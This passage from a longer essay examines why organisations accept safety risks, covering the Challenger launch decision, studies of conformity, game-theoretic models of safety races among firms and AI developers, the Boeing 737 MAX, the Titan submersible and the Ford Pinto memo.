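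Vaughan sees such silences as part of a wider pattern she calls structural secrecy. The division of labour can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody means to conceal it. NASA's readiness reviews had four tiers, and tough questions were encouraged, but reviewers at the top depended on the project group for data and analysis. Once that group had judged erosion acceptable, each higher tier was checking a conclusion based on the judgement of those below. NASA's own safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel visited infrequently, and problems reached safety staff only if engineers had already classed them as serious.

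Record-keeping had a similar effect. Project staff did not log erosion as an anomaly if it fell within earlier experience, so as erosion recurred, there was less to report. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, told the Presidential Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

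How much was hidden is debatable. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and that the question was how they defined the risk. But John Young, the chief astronaut, described a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had heard of. Headquarters received a full history of the damage at a briefing in August 1985, which the Presidential Commission considered detailed enough to have required a repair before the next flight. However, officials were also told at the briefing that it was safe to keep flying. Structural secrecy therefore explains the missing warning about cold better than it explains the decision at headquarters, where officials knew about the damage and accepted the project's interpretation.

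### What 24 safe flights could show

The 24 earlier flights Mulloy appealed to are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 0.117. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect record over 24 flights is therefore still compatible with a nearly 12 per cent chance of disaster on each flight.

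That figure is an upper limit, not the most likely rate. Two of the shuttle programme's 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, a rate of 1.5 per cent. But NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to bring the upper limit below 1 per cent, which would have taken more than 12 years at its target of 24 flights a year.

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were, so the flight record gave little basis for choosing between estimates that differed a thousandfold. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is no evidence that the next is safe.

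The calculation also assumes that flights are alike, but none of the 24 earlier flights had flown with joints colder than 53°F. Even the weak reassurance from those flights therefore did not apply to Challenger's last launch, at 31°F.

Counting only disasters also ignores the evidence from damaged rings. That evening, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest only about once in 300 times. The stronger leak test might explain part of this, since all four cold flights came after Marshall introduced it for these joints. Yet among the 15 flights with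 that test, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warmer ones, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done such an analysis.

### Why people go along

Vaughan's account covers whole organisations over years, while psychologists have studied what happens to individuals over an hour or so. Some of their findings help explain what happened on the evening of the conference.

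In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Among 123 students, about 37 per cent of answers on those rounds followed the group, whereas people judging alone made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the students never followed the group. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell by about three quarters. At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Thompson supported each other and spoke up, but the telephone line was on mute while they argued. When it reopened, the listeners in Alabama and Florida heard only the company's recommendation to launch, so any of them who had doubts had no ally.

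In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, begun in 1961, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man in the next room increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, nine of 40 did, and when two fellow volunteers refused to continue, only four of 40 did. Milgram thought the volunteers had handed responsibility to an authority. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher later argued that volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, nobody continued after being told they had no choice, which is hard to explain as obedience to orders. Haslam and Reicher's explanation also fits the Challenger case better, because NASA never ordered Thiokol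 to change its recommendation, and Lund said that Marshall's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that close-knit groups suppress doubts to stay unanimous, a pattern he called groupthink. He built the theory on political fiascos such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Experiments have given it only weak support. Matie Flowers (1977) found that groups with a directive leader suggested fewer solutions and used fewer facts, but that the group's closeness, which was central to the theory, made no difference. In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller found little support for the full model. The shuttle conference fits groupthink poorly, because people from two organisations argued openly for about two hours. However, Mason's call for a management decision resembles the directive leadership in Flowers's experiment.

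People also keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had not felt able to raise an important concern with a superior. They mentioned fear of a bad reputation or a damaged relationship more often than fear of outright punishment. Boisjoly, by contrast, said he stopped objecting because he had had his say and thought managers were entitled to decide. Reprisal was still possible. After Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified about his own objections, the company demoted him and reinstated him only after protests from Washington.

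Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) ran the experiment closest to Vaughan's theory. They asked people, some of them NASA staff, to judge a manager who had launched a spacecraft without looking into a known problem. The decision was the same each time, but the outcome varied. Participants rated the manager almost as highly when the mission survived only by luck as when it succeeded without a near miss, and much lower when it failed. This is good evidence that people treat near misses as successes, which is one step in the process Vaughan describes, but no experiment of this kind can show a standard shifting over four years.

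### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil refineries, railways and nuclear plants. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and narrowed 147 papers to 33. The recurring themes were a growing tolerance of risk, production pressure, workplace culture and the absence of bad consequences. The reviewers also describe an analysis in which reports of anomalies fell before each of NASA's two shuttle disasters. The analysts thought staff had grown used to the anomalies rather than fixed them, but a count of reports alone cannot show which happened.

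The review shows that people in many industries find the idea useful, but it is weak evidence that the process causes accidents. Most of the literature is conceptual, and the reviewers used no tool for grading its quality. They also searched for papers using the theory's own terms, so they were unlikely to find cases where people tolerated a deviation for years without harm, or noticed it and corrected it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory to AI companies, cites the review as consistent evidence from every sector it examined, but that claim is too strong given how the reviewers chose the papers.

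A better test would follow many deviations from the day somebody first accepts them, and count how many grow, how many shrink and how many end in harm.

### Does the account excuse managers?

Normalisation of deviance can happen without anyone knowingly doing wrong. Barkett and colleagues stress that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, unlike the amoral calculator, who knowingly breaks a rule for some advantage. An obvious objection is that this account is too lenient. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's harsher view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that by not telling senior officials they failed to prevent a predictable accident.

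Vaughan replies that blaming individuals is easy and leaves the causes in place. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, but tight budgets and schedule pressure returned, and NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting another known fault. Vaughan still wants people held to account, and she supports the Columbia investigators' demand that the White House and Congress take responsibility for the strains their decisions had created. She worked on the investigation's staff, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

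The reply is convincing about what to repair, but it doesn't settle how much blame individuals deserve. Reinartz could have telephoned his superior. McDonald worked under the same pressures and kept arguing for a delay after his own company gave way, saying he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. A manager can sincerely believe a launch is safe and still be at fault for how he came to believe it. Hardy's statement that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection suggests he did not think he was gambling with lives, but it also left the decision to a contractor that had just heard how appalled he was.

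## The view that competition makes caution too expensive

Rasmussen and Vaughan explained how people stop noticing a danger. But managers might see a danger clearly, want to avoid it, and still cut the safety margin because they expect a less careful rival to take their customers. If so, urging them to be more careful will do little good, because they would still expect to lose customers if their rivals were less careful.

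*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes this argument about AI companies, though most of it applies to any industry. A careful company pays for tests and research, gives up products it cannot make safe and delays others until they are safe. It bears these costs immediately. The delay may cost more than the tests, because the first company to sell a product can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can hire scarce staff before its rivals do.

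The benefits of caution come later, and many go to other people. When a car's brakes fail, the car may hit a pedestrian who never bought anything from the manufacturer. Unless a court or a regulator makes the company pay, that harm does not appear in its accounts. Customers can reward safe products, and a bad reputation costs a company money, but only if customers can tell which products are safe. As Askell and colleagues point out, consumers cannot check aviation software for themselves.

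The result may be a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts back on safety because its competitors do or might, and all end up worse off than if they had all been careful.

### A race between two firms

An invented game shows when this happens. Two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each decides whether to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 90 per cent of the time. A careful winner's product always works, but a fast winner's product fails with probability *p*, and then the firm earns nothing.

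Suppose *p* is 20 per cent. If both firms are careful, each earns 50 on average. If only one is fast, it wins 90 per cent of the time and its product works in four fifths of those cases, so it earns an average of 72, while its careful rival earns 10. If both are fast, each earns 40.

| A firm's average earnings | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 10 |
| Firm is fast | 72 | 40 |

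A firm earns more by going fast whatever its rival does. It earns 72 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 10 if the rival also goes fast. Both firms therefore go fast and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. This happens even though neither has misjudged the risk. Trust doesn't help either, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 22 by going fast.

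The best choice changes as the product becomes more dangerous. Against a careful rival, a fast firm earns 90(1 − *p*), which is less than the 50 it would earn by being careful once *p* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Against a fast rival, it earns 50(1 − *p*), which is less than the 10 it would earn by being careful only once *p* exceeds 80 per cent. Above 80 per cent, a firm therefore does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Between 44 and 80 per cent, each firm does best by doing what the other does. It is then stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. At *p* = 50 per cent, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to be careful too. At 70 per cent, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent.

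A firm that loses only its prize when its product fails has little reason to be cautious unless failure is likely. If *p* were 1 per cent and a failure killed thousands of outsiders, both firms would still go fast.

A penalty for failure can correct this. At *p* = 20 per cent, a firm that goes fast against a careful rival wins and then fails 18 per cent of the time, so a penalty *F* lowers its average earnings to 72 − 0.18*F*. If *F* exceeds about 122, this is less than the 50 it would earn by being careful, and mutual caution becomes stable. But a firm that expects its rival to go fast will still go fast itself until its average earnings from doing so, 40 − 0.1*F*, fall below the 10 it would earn by being careful. Making mutual caution the only outcome therefore requires a penalty above 300.

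Both penalties are larger than the market the firms are competing for, so a firm may be unable to pay. If courts punish only half of all failures, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Reducing the advantage of speed may be easier, for example by making every firm complete the same tests before it can sell. If a fast firm beat a careful one less than 60 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent, both firms in the game would choose caution without any penalty.

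Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the numbers in the table. Firms cooperate more easily when they gain more from all being careful (the 50), lose less if they are careful and a rival is not (the 10), gain less from being careless while a rival is careful (the 72) and suffer more if all are careless (the 40).

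### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is small, teams differ little in capability, so a team can easily overtake a more capable one by dropping its precautions.

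Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

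In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. However, it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut only adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

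If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ and enmity *e* between the teams, it can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions to overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

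Setting *μ* at 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety can, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

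Surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. When *μ* and *e* are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Adding more teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take the risks, and they seldom win when there are many teams. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

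This result is not enough reason for companies to hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach. Their result is also about knowing how capable a rival is, and knowing how careful it is could have the opposite effect. In the two-firm game, a firm facing a risk between 44 and 80 per cent needs some reason to believe that the other will be careful.

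In this model, the teams suffer fully from any disaster but still race if they care enough about who wins. Harm to outsiders makes a race worse, but a race can start without it.

### What later models change

Other modellers have since varied the competitors, the rules and what each side knows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews this work. Since 2020, Han and colleagues have used evolutionary models, in which competitors tend to copy whatever has worked best, to examine how regulation and differences between competitors alter the amount of unsafe behaviour. Studies of international races, including those by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), Polborn (2025) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), have examined how uncertainty and information can lead competitors to deploy risky technology or spend too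 little on safety.

Modellers in this literature often conclude that competition encourages risk, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they generally assume from the start that safety slows a competitor down.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's own model, two players choose between a safe and an unsafe move in every round, so each can react to the other. A safe move takes a player forward one step. An unsafe move takes the player forward one and a half steps and brings a larger immediate reward, but raises the chance of a setback if that player wins or ties. A player who is always unsafe reaches the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe.

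When players strongly favoured the strategy with the highest payoff, the unsafe strategy did best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then respond to the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start safe and then respond. In the two-firm game, by contrast, a firm can ignore its rival once the risk exceeds 80 per cent, because caution is then always the better choice. But the ranking of the four strategies depends on players reliably copying success. To match the choices of people in their experiment, the researchers had to assume much more random behaviour, which spread the players across several strategies.

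Repeated competition can also make caution stable without a penalty. Suppose the two firms in the earlier game compete again with each new product, and each is careful until the other goes fast, after which both always go fast. At *p* = 20 per cent, a firm that cheats gains 22 once and then loses 10 in every later round. Caution is the better choice if there is always at least a 69 per cent chance of another round. But the firms must be able to see whether the other was careful, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating if the first winner takes everything. It is therefore much harder to keep firms careful in a race for a single decisive prize, which Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, than in a market where the same companies compete every few years.

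### The assumptions that carry the conclusions

The most important assumption is that companies benefit from entering a market first, which Askell and colleagues accept may be false. A company that enters late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

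Askell and colleagues also analyse companies as if these cared only about profit, although they do not find this plausible. The people who run, invest in and work for companies usually care whether the products hurt anyone, which pushes companies toward caution. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, because a manager who is sure that every rival is ruthless has less reason to hold back.

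The result also depends on who gets the market if a fast winner fails. In the two-firm game, nobody does. If the rival took over instead, caution would always be the better choice once *p* exceeded 44 per cent, rather than 80. Speed would still be the better choice at 20 per cent, so the prospect of gaining a failed rival's customers makes caution worthwhile only when the danger is large.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

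In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised fuel savings of up to 15 per cent. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737, which American regulators had first certified in 1967. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told staff he did not expect the company to put new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably an entirely new aircraft, perhaps ready toward the end of the decade.

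That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, according to a New York Times account cited by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. On 20 July the airline announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 of a version with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched that version in August as the 737 MAX, with commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that developing the 737 with new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

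A competitor's move had reversed Boeing's plans in about seven months. The danger came from how Boeing handled the consequences of modifying an old aircraft. The decision was not reckless in itself, since Airbus was doing the same thing.

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in certain conditions, which could lead to a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). To counter the pitching, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

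Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Simulator training costs airlines money and takes pilots away from flying, and simulators were scarce. In January 2020, American Airlines still had only one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that computer-based training was "a design objective". In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the two models. By the time the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in 2017, Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million to Southwest alone. In July 2014, two years before the FAA made even a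 provisional decision, Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator.

The aim affected both the aircraft's design and how Boeing described it. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computer-based speed reading, as on Boeing's larger 787, to check the ordinary one. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In June that year employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

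MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could make the system go wrong. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and had found the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

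In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Teal, who had approved the redesign, said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

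On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

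### Boeing's reply, and how well the case fits

Responding to the committee's report, Boeing (2020) said it had cooperated fully with the inquiry, was working to strengthen its safety culture, and had used many recommendations from outside experts and authorities in revising the aircraft. In parts of the statement carried by Business Jet Traveler, the company also acknowledged mistakes and hard lessons. Boeing planned to connect MCAS to both sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

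Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that the rules had not required it to hand over the documents containing the test pilot's result. The committee answered that if an aircraft could comply and still crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault, and both claims could be true. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival has little reason to do more than the rules require, which makes weak rules more dangerous in a competitive industry.

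Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who managed the MAX programme, both said they had been largely unaware of the contract that promised Southwest a rebate. If that is true, the rebate did not influence them directly. It is better evidence of how much Boeing's sales staff thought the promise of no simulator training was worth to an airline.

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest possible rebate to Southwest. If only the rebate had been at stake, avoiding simulator training would have made financial sense for Boeing only if it raised the risk of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. But other airlines might also have demanded compensation or bought from Airbus, so Boeing could have gained from taking a somewhat larger risk. However, the firms in the two-firm game know the odds, whereas the engineer who approved the MCAS redesign said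 he did not know how the system worked. Competition helps explain why Boeing wanted a cheap and familiar aircraft quickly, but it is less helpful in explaining why nobody told him about the single sensor.

Fines added little to the cost. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, then agreed not to prosecute if the company paid $1.1 billion in fines and took remedial measures. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge by victims' families to the deal in March 2026. The families asked the full court to review that decision in April, according to *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026).

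Boeing could probably also have afforded more caution. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that the company made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million rebate would have taken 7 or 8 per cent of that. The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares and another $17.4 billion on dividends, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. A new aircraft would have taken years however much Boeing spent, and American Airlines was not going to wait. But a second sensor reading, a line in the manual and a few hours in a simulator would not have taken years, and Boeing could have paid for them while still competing with Airbus.

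## The view that leaders knowingly trade safety for gain

Boeing's project engineer said he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor, but some leaders know about a danger and go ahead anyway. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of companies that break rules. Some disagree with a rule on principle, some are incompetent, and some are amoral calculators, which break the rule because they expect to gain more than they lose. Kagan and Scholz thought all three existed, but according to Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the amoral calculator became the most widely accepted model of corporate crime.

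There are several good reasons to accept this model. Leaders often hear more warnings than anyone else, because staff bring their worries to them. They gain early, while the loss may come years later and fall on passengers, neighbours or creditors. Some executives have admitted to reasoning this way. In an American price-fixing case, managers at electrical equipment companies said they had known they were breaking the law. Researchers have also repeatedly found more law-breaking among companies under competitive or financial strain, though strain could equally lead people to overlook a danger.

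### When a risk pays

A calculator takes a risk when

G > p × L

where G is the decision-maker's gain, p is the chance of failing or being caught, and L is the loss that the decision-maker personally bears if that happens. Most of the argument is about L, which can be far smaller than the harm done.

Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $10 million but adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so an owner liable for the full loss would run the test. But shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they have invested. If their company is worth $300 million, their expected loss is $6 million, so they gain by skipping the test, while victims and creditors bear the rest of the loss.

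The manager who makes the decision may have even less to lose. Suppose the manager would receive a bonus of 1 per cent of the saving, or $100,000, and would lose a job worth $2 million if there were an accident. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected personal loss is $40,000. If that risk is spread evenly over ten years and the manager leaves after two, the chance of an accident before then is about 0.4 per cent, and the expected loss falls to $8,000. A penalty would have to exceed $25 million to deter this manager, compared with $5 million for one who stayed all ten years. Making managers repay bonuses after they have left would help close that gap.

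Raising the penalty may not deter misconduct, because shareholders can offset its effect on the manager. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a company whose shareholders profit from misconduct and write the manager's contract to encourage it. If the government fines the manager, the shareholders can offer a larger stake in the profits, promise to cover the fine, or buy insurance against it. If an insurer paid a $25 million fine, the manager in the example would have as much reason to skip the test as before. Discounts for companies that report themselves can also backfire, since they make misconduct more profitable while it lasts.

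Admati and colleagues assume that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. In support, they cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies come to light. Their model explains well how a company could make a penalty ineffective, but it can't show how many companies do.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, sold places on dives to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its submersible, Titan, had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing five people, including the pilot, chief executive Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces the warnings back more than five years.

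In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull. Rush recorded the two-hour meeting that followed, in which he said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this approach was now "fundamentally opposite" to the one Rush wanted. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him, alleging that he had given the agency confidential information. OSHA never began its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December. Meanwhile, more than 20 submersible experts signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's established practices.

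In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering, Tony Nissen, refused to approve dives to the Titanic because the submersible's hull was flexing too much. A pilot then found a large crack in the hull. OceanGate used it for at least one more dive with people aboard before retiring it, and Rush dismissed Nissen. The company told customers that it had cancelled that year's expedition because of a problem with the support ship, and did not mention the crack.

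OceanGate built a second hull, which made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before the company began taking customers to the wreck. Submersible operators commonly ask an independent classification society to check a design, but nobody had certified, inspected or classed Titan. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as they neared the surface, and the hull's strain readings were different afterwards. When a contractor raised customers' concerns about the bang, a director told her that she had a bad attitude and that "we're cowboys". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

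By then the company was short of money. It spent customers' fees, often paid years ahead, on running costs. Rush advanced OceanGate $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and managers asked employees to go without pay for a time. Titan stood outdoors for much of the Canadian winter without a cover, although a storage firm had offered one for $1,750. For the 2023 season OceanGate chartered a cheaper support ship that had to tow Titan, and towing made Titan nearly impossible to inspect at sea.

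Rush also left the post of director of engineering empty that season. Nissen's refusal had blocked the 2019 expedition, and the U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Rush wanted nobody in a position to do the same again. Investigators also found that OceanGate had used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage staff and contractors from raising concerns. The company went through its liability waiver in detail with customers only after they had paid and travelled to the port. Investigators considered this timing a deliberate way to pressure them to sign.

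Much of this fits the calculator model well. Rush heard specific warnings from qualified people, he needed the dives to go ahead, and the waivers reduced what an accident might cost the company.

### What it means that Rush was aboard

A waiver could not protect Rush's own life, which became part of L once he took the controls. To someone weighing gain against risk, the dive would then have made sense only if the gain was enormous or the risk very small. If he had thought the hull was about to fail, he could have sent another pilot or cancelled. He had also taken the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone in 2018. His presence on the last dive is strong evidence that he did not expect the hull to fail that day.

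It is weaker evidence about smaller risks. A founder might accept some danger of death to save a collapsing company, and mountaineers accept it for less. Rush's removal of people who could object may also have been deliberate, even if his confidence in the hull was sincere. He didn't need to know that the hull was damaged to realise that an engineer might say so and stop the expedition. The removals also left fewer people who might have changed his mind.

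The U.S. Coast Guard's report is inconsistent about what Rush knew. It says in one place that he was aware of odd readings and possible damage from 2022, and in another that OceanGate had not reviewed the readings, had misunderstood them or had wilfully ignored them. Staff had plotted strain against time, which hid a change that would have been clear if they had plotted it against depth. If Rush had survived, the investigators would have recommended that prosecutors consider a criminal case, but they based this on negligence, which a person can commit without recognising the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board's separate report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), lists OceanGate's inadequate engineering process as one of the safety issues. OceanGate therefore also plausibly fits Kagan and Scholz's description of an incompetent company.

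### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known evidence for the amoral calculator is a 1973 memo from Ford. The company's Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. The memo compared the costs and benefits of a change to reduce fuel leaks in crashes:

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
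| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burnt vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing the vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

In the popular story, Ford left the Pinto unchanged because it calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a fix. The number of vehicles in that calculation should have raised doubts, because Ford built only about 3 million Pintos.

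The law professor Gary Schwartz investigated the story in a 1991 article in the Rutgers Law Review. According to a summary of his findings by the trade publication WardsAuto, the memo was about American vehicles in general and dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. Ford had written it for federal regulators and put a value on a human life because the regulators did. The memo did not cover what Ford might have to pay victims in court, so it could not have shown that paying them was cheaper than a redesign.

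The mistaken reading lasted a long time. Vaughan still cited the memo in 1998 as support for the calculator model, in an article criticising that model. A year later Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford had never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They saw the Pinto as a routine outcome of the work of separate parts of the company, much as Rasmussen thought the Zeebrugge disaster grew out of separate savings.

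There is still evidence against Ford. The law professor Richard Epstein recounted that, before the company's criminal trial in Indiana in 1980, critics accused it of rushing to sell a car weighing under 2,000 pounds for under $2,000 and pointed to its own tests of the prototype's rear end. The jury acquitted Ford. In a separate civil case, however, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages in 1981, finding evidence that managers knew from crash tests how vulnerable the fuel tank was and had put off cheap repairs to save money. Those tests are much better evidence of a deliberate trade-off than the memo, which does not show what anyone at Ford believed about the Pinto.

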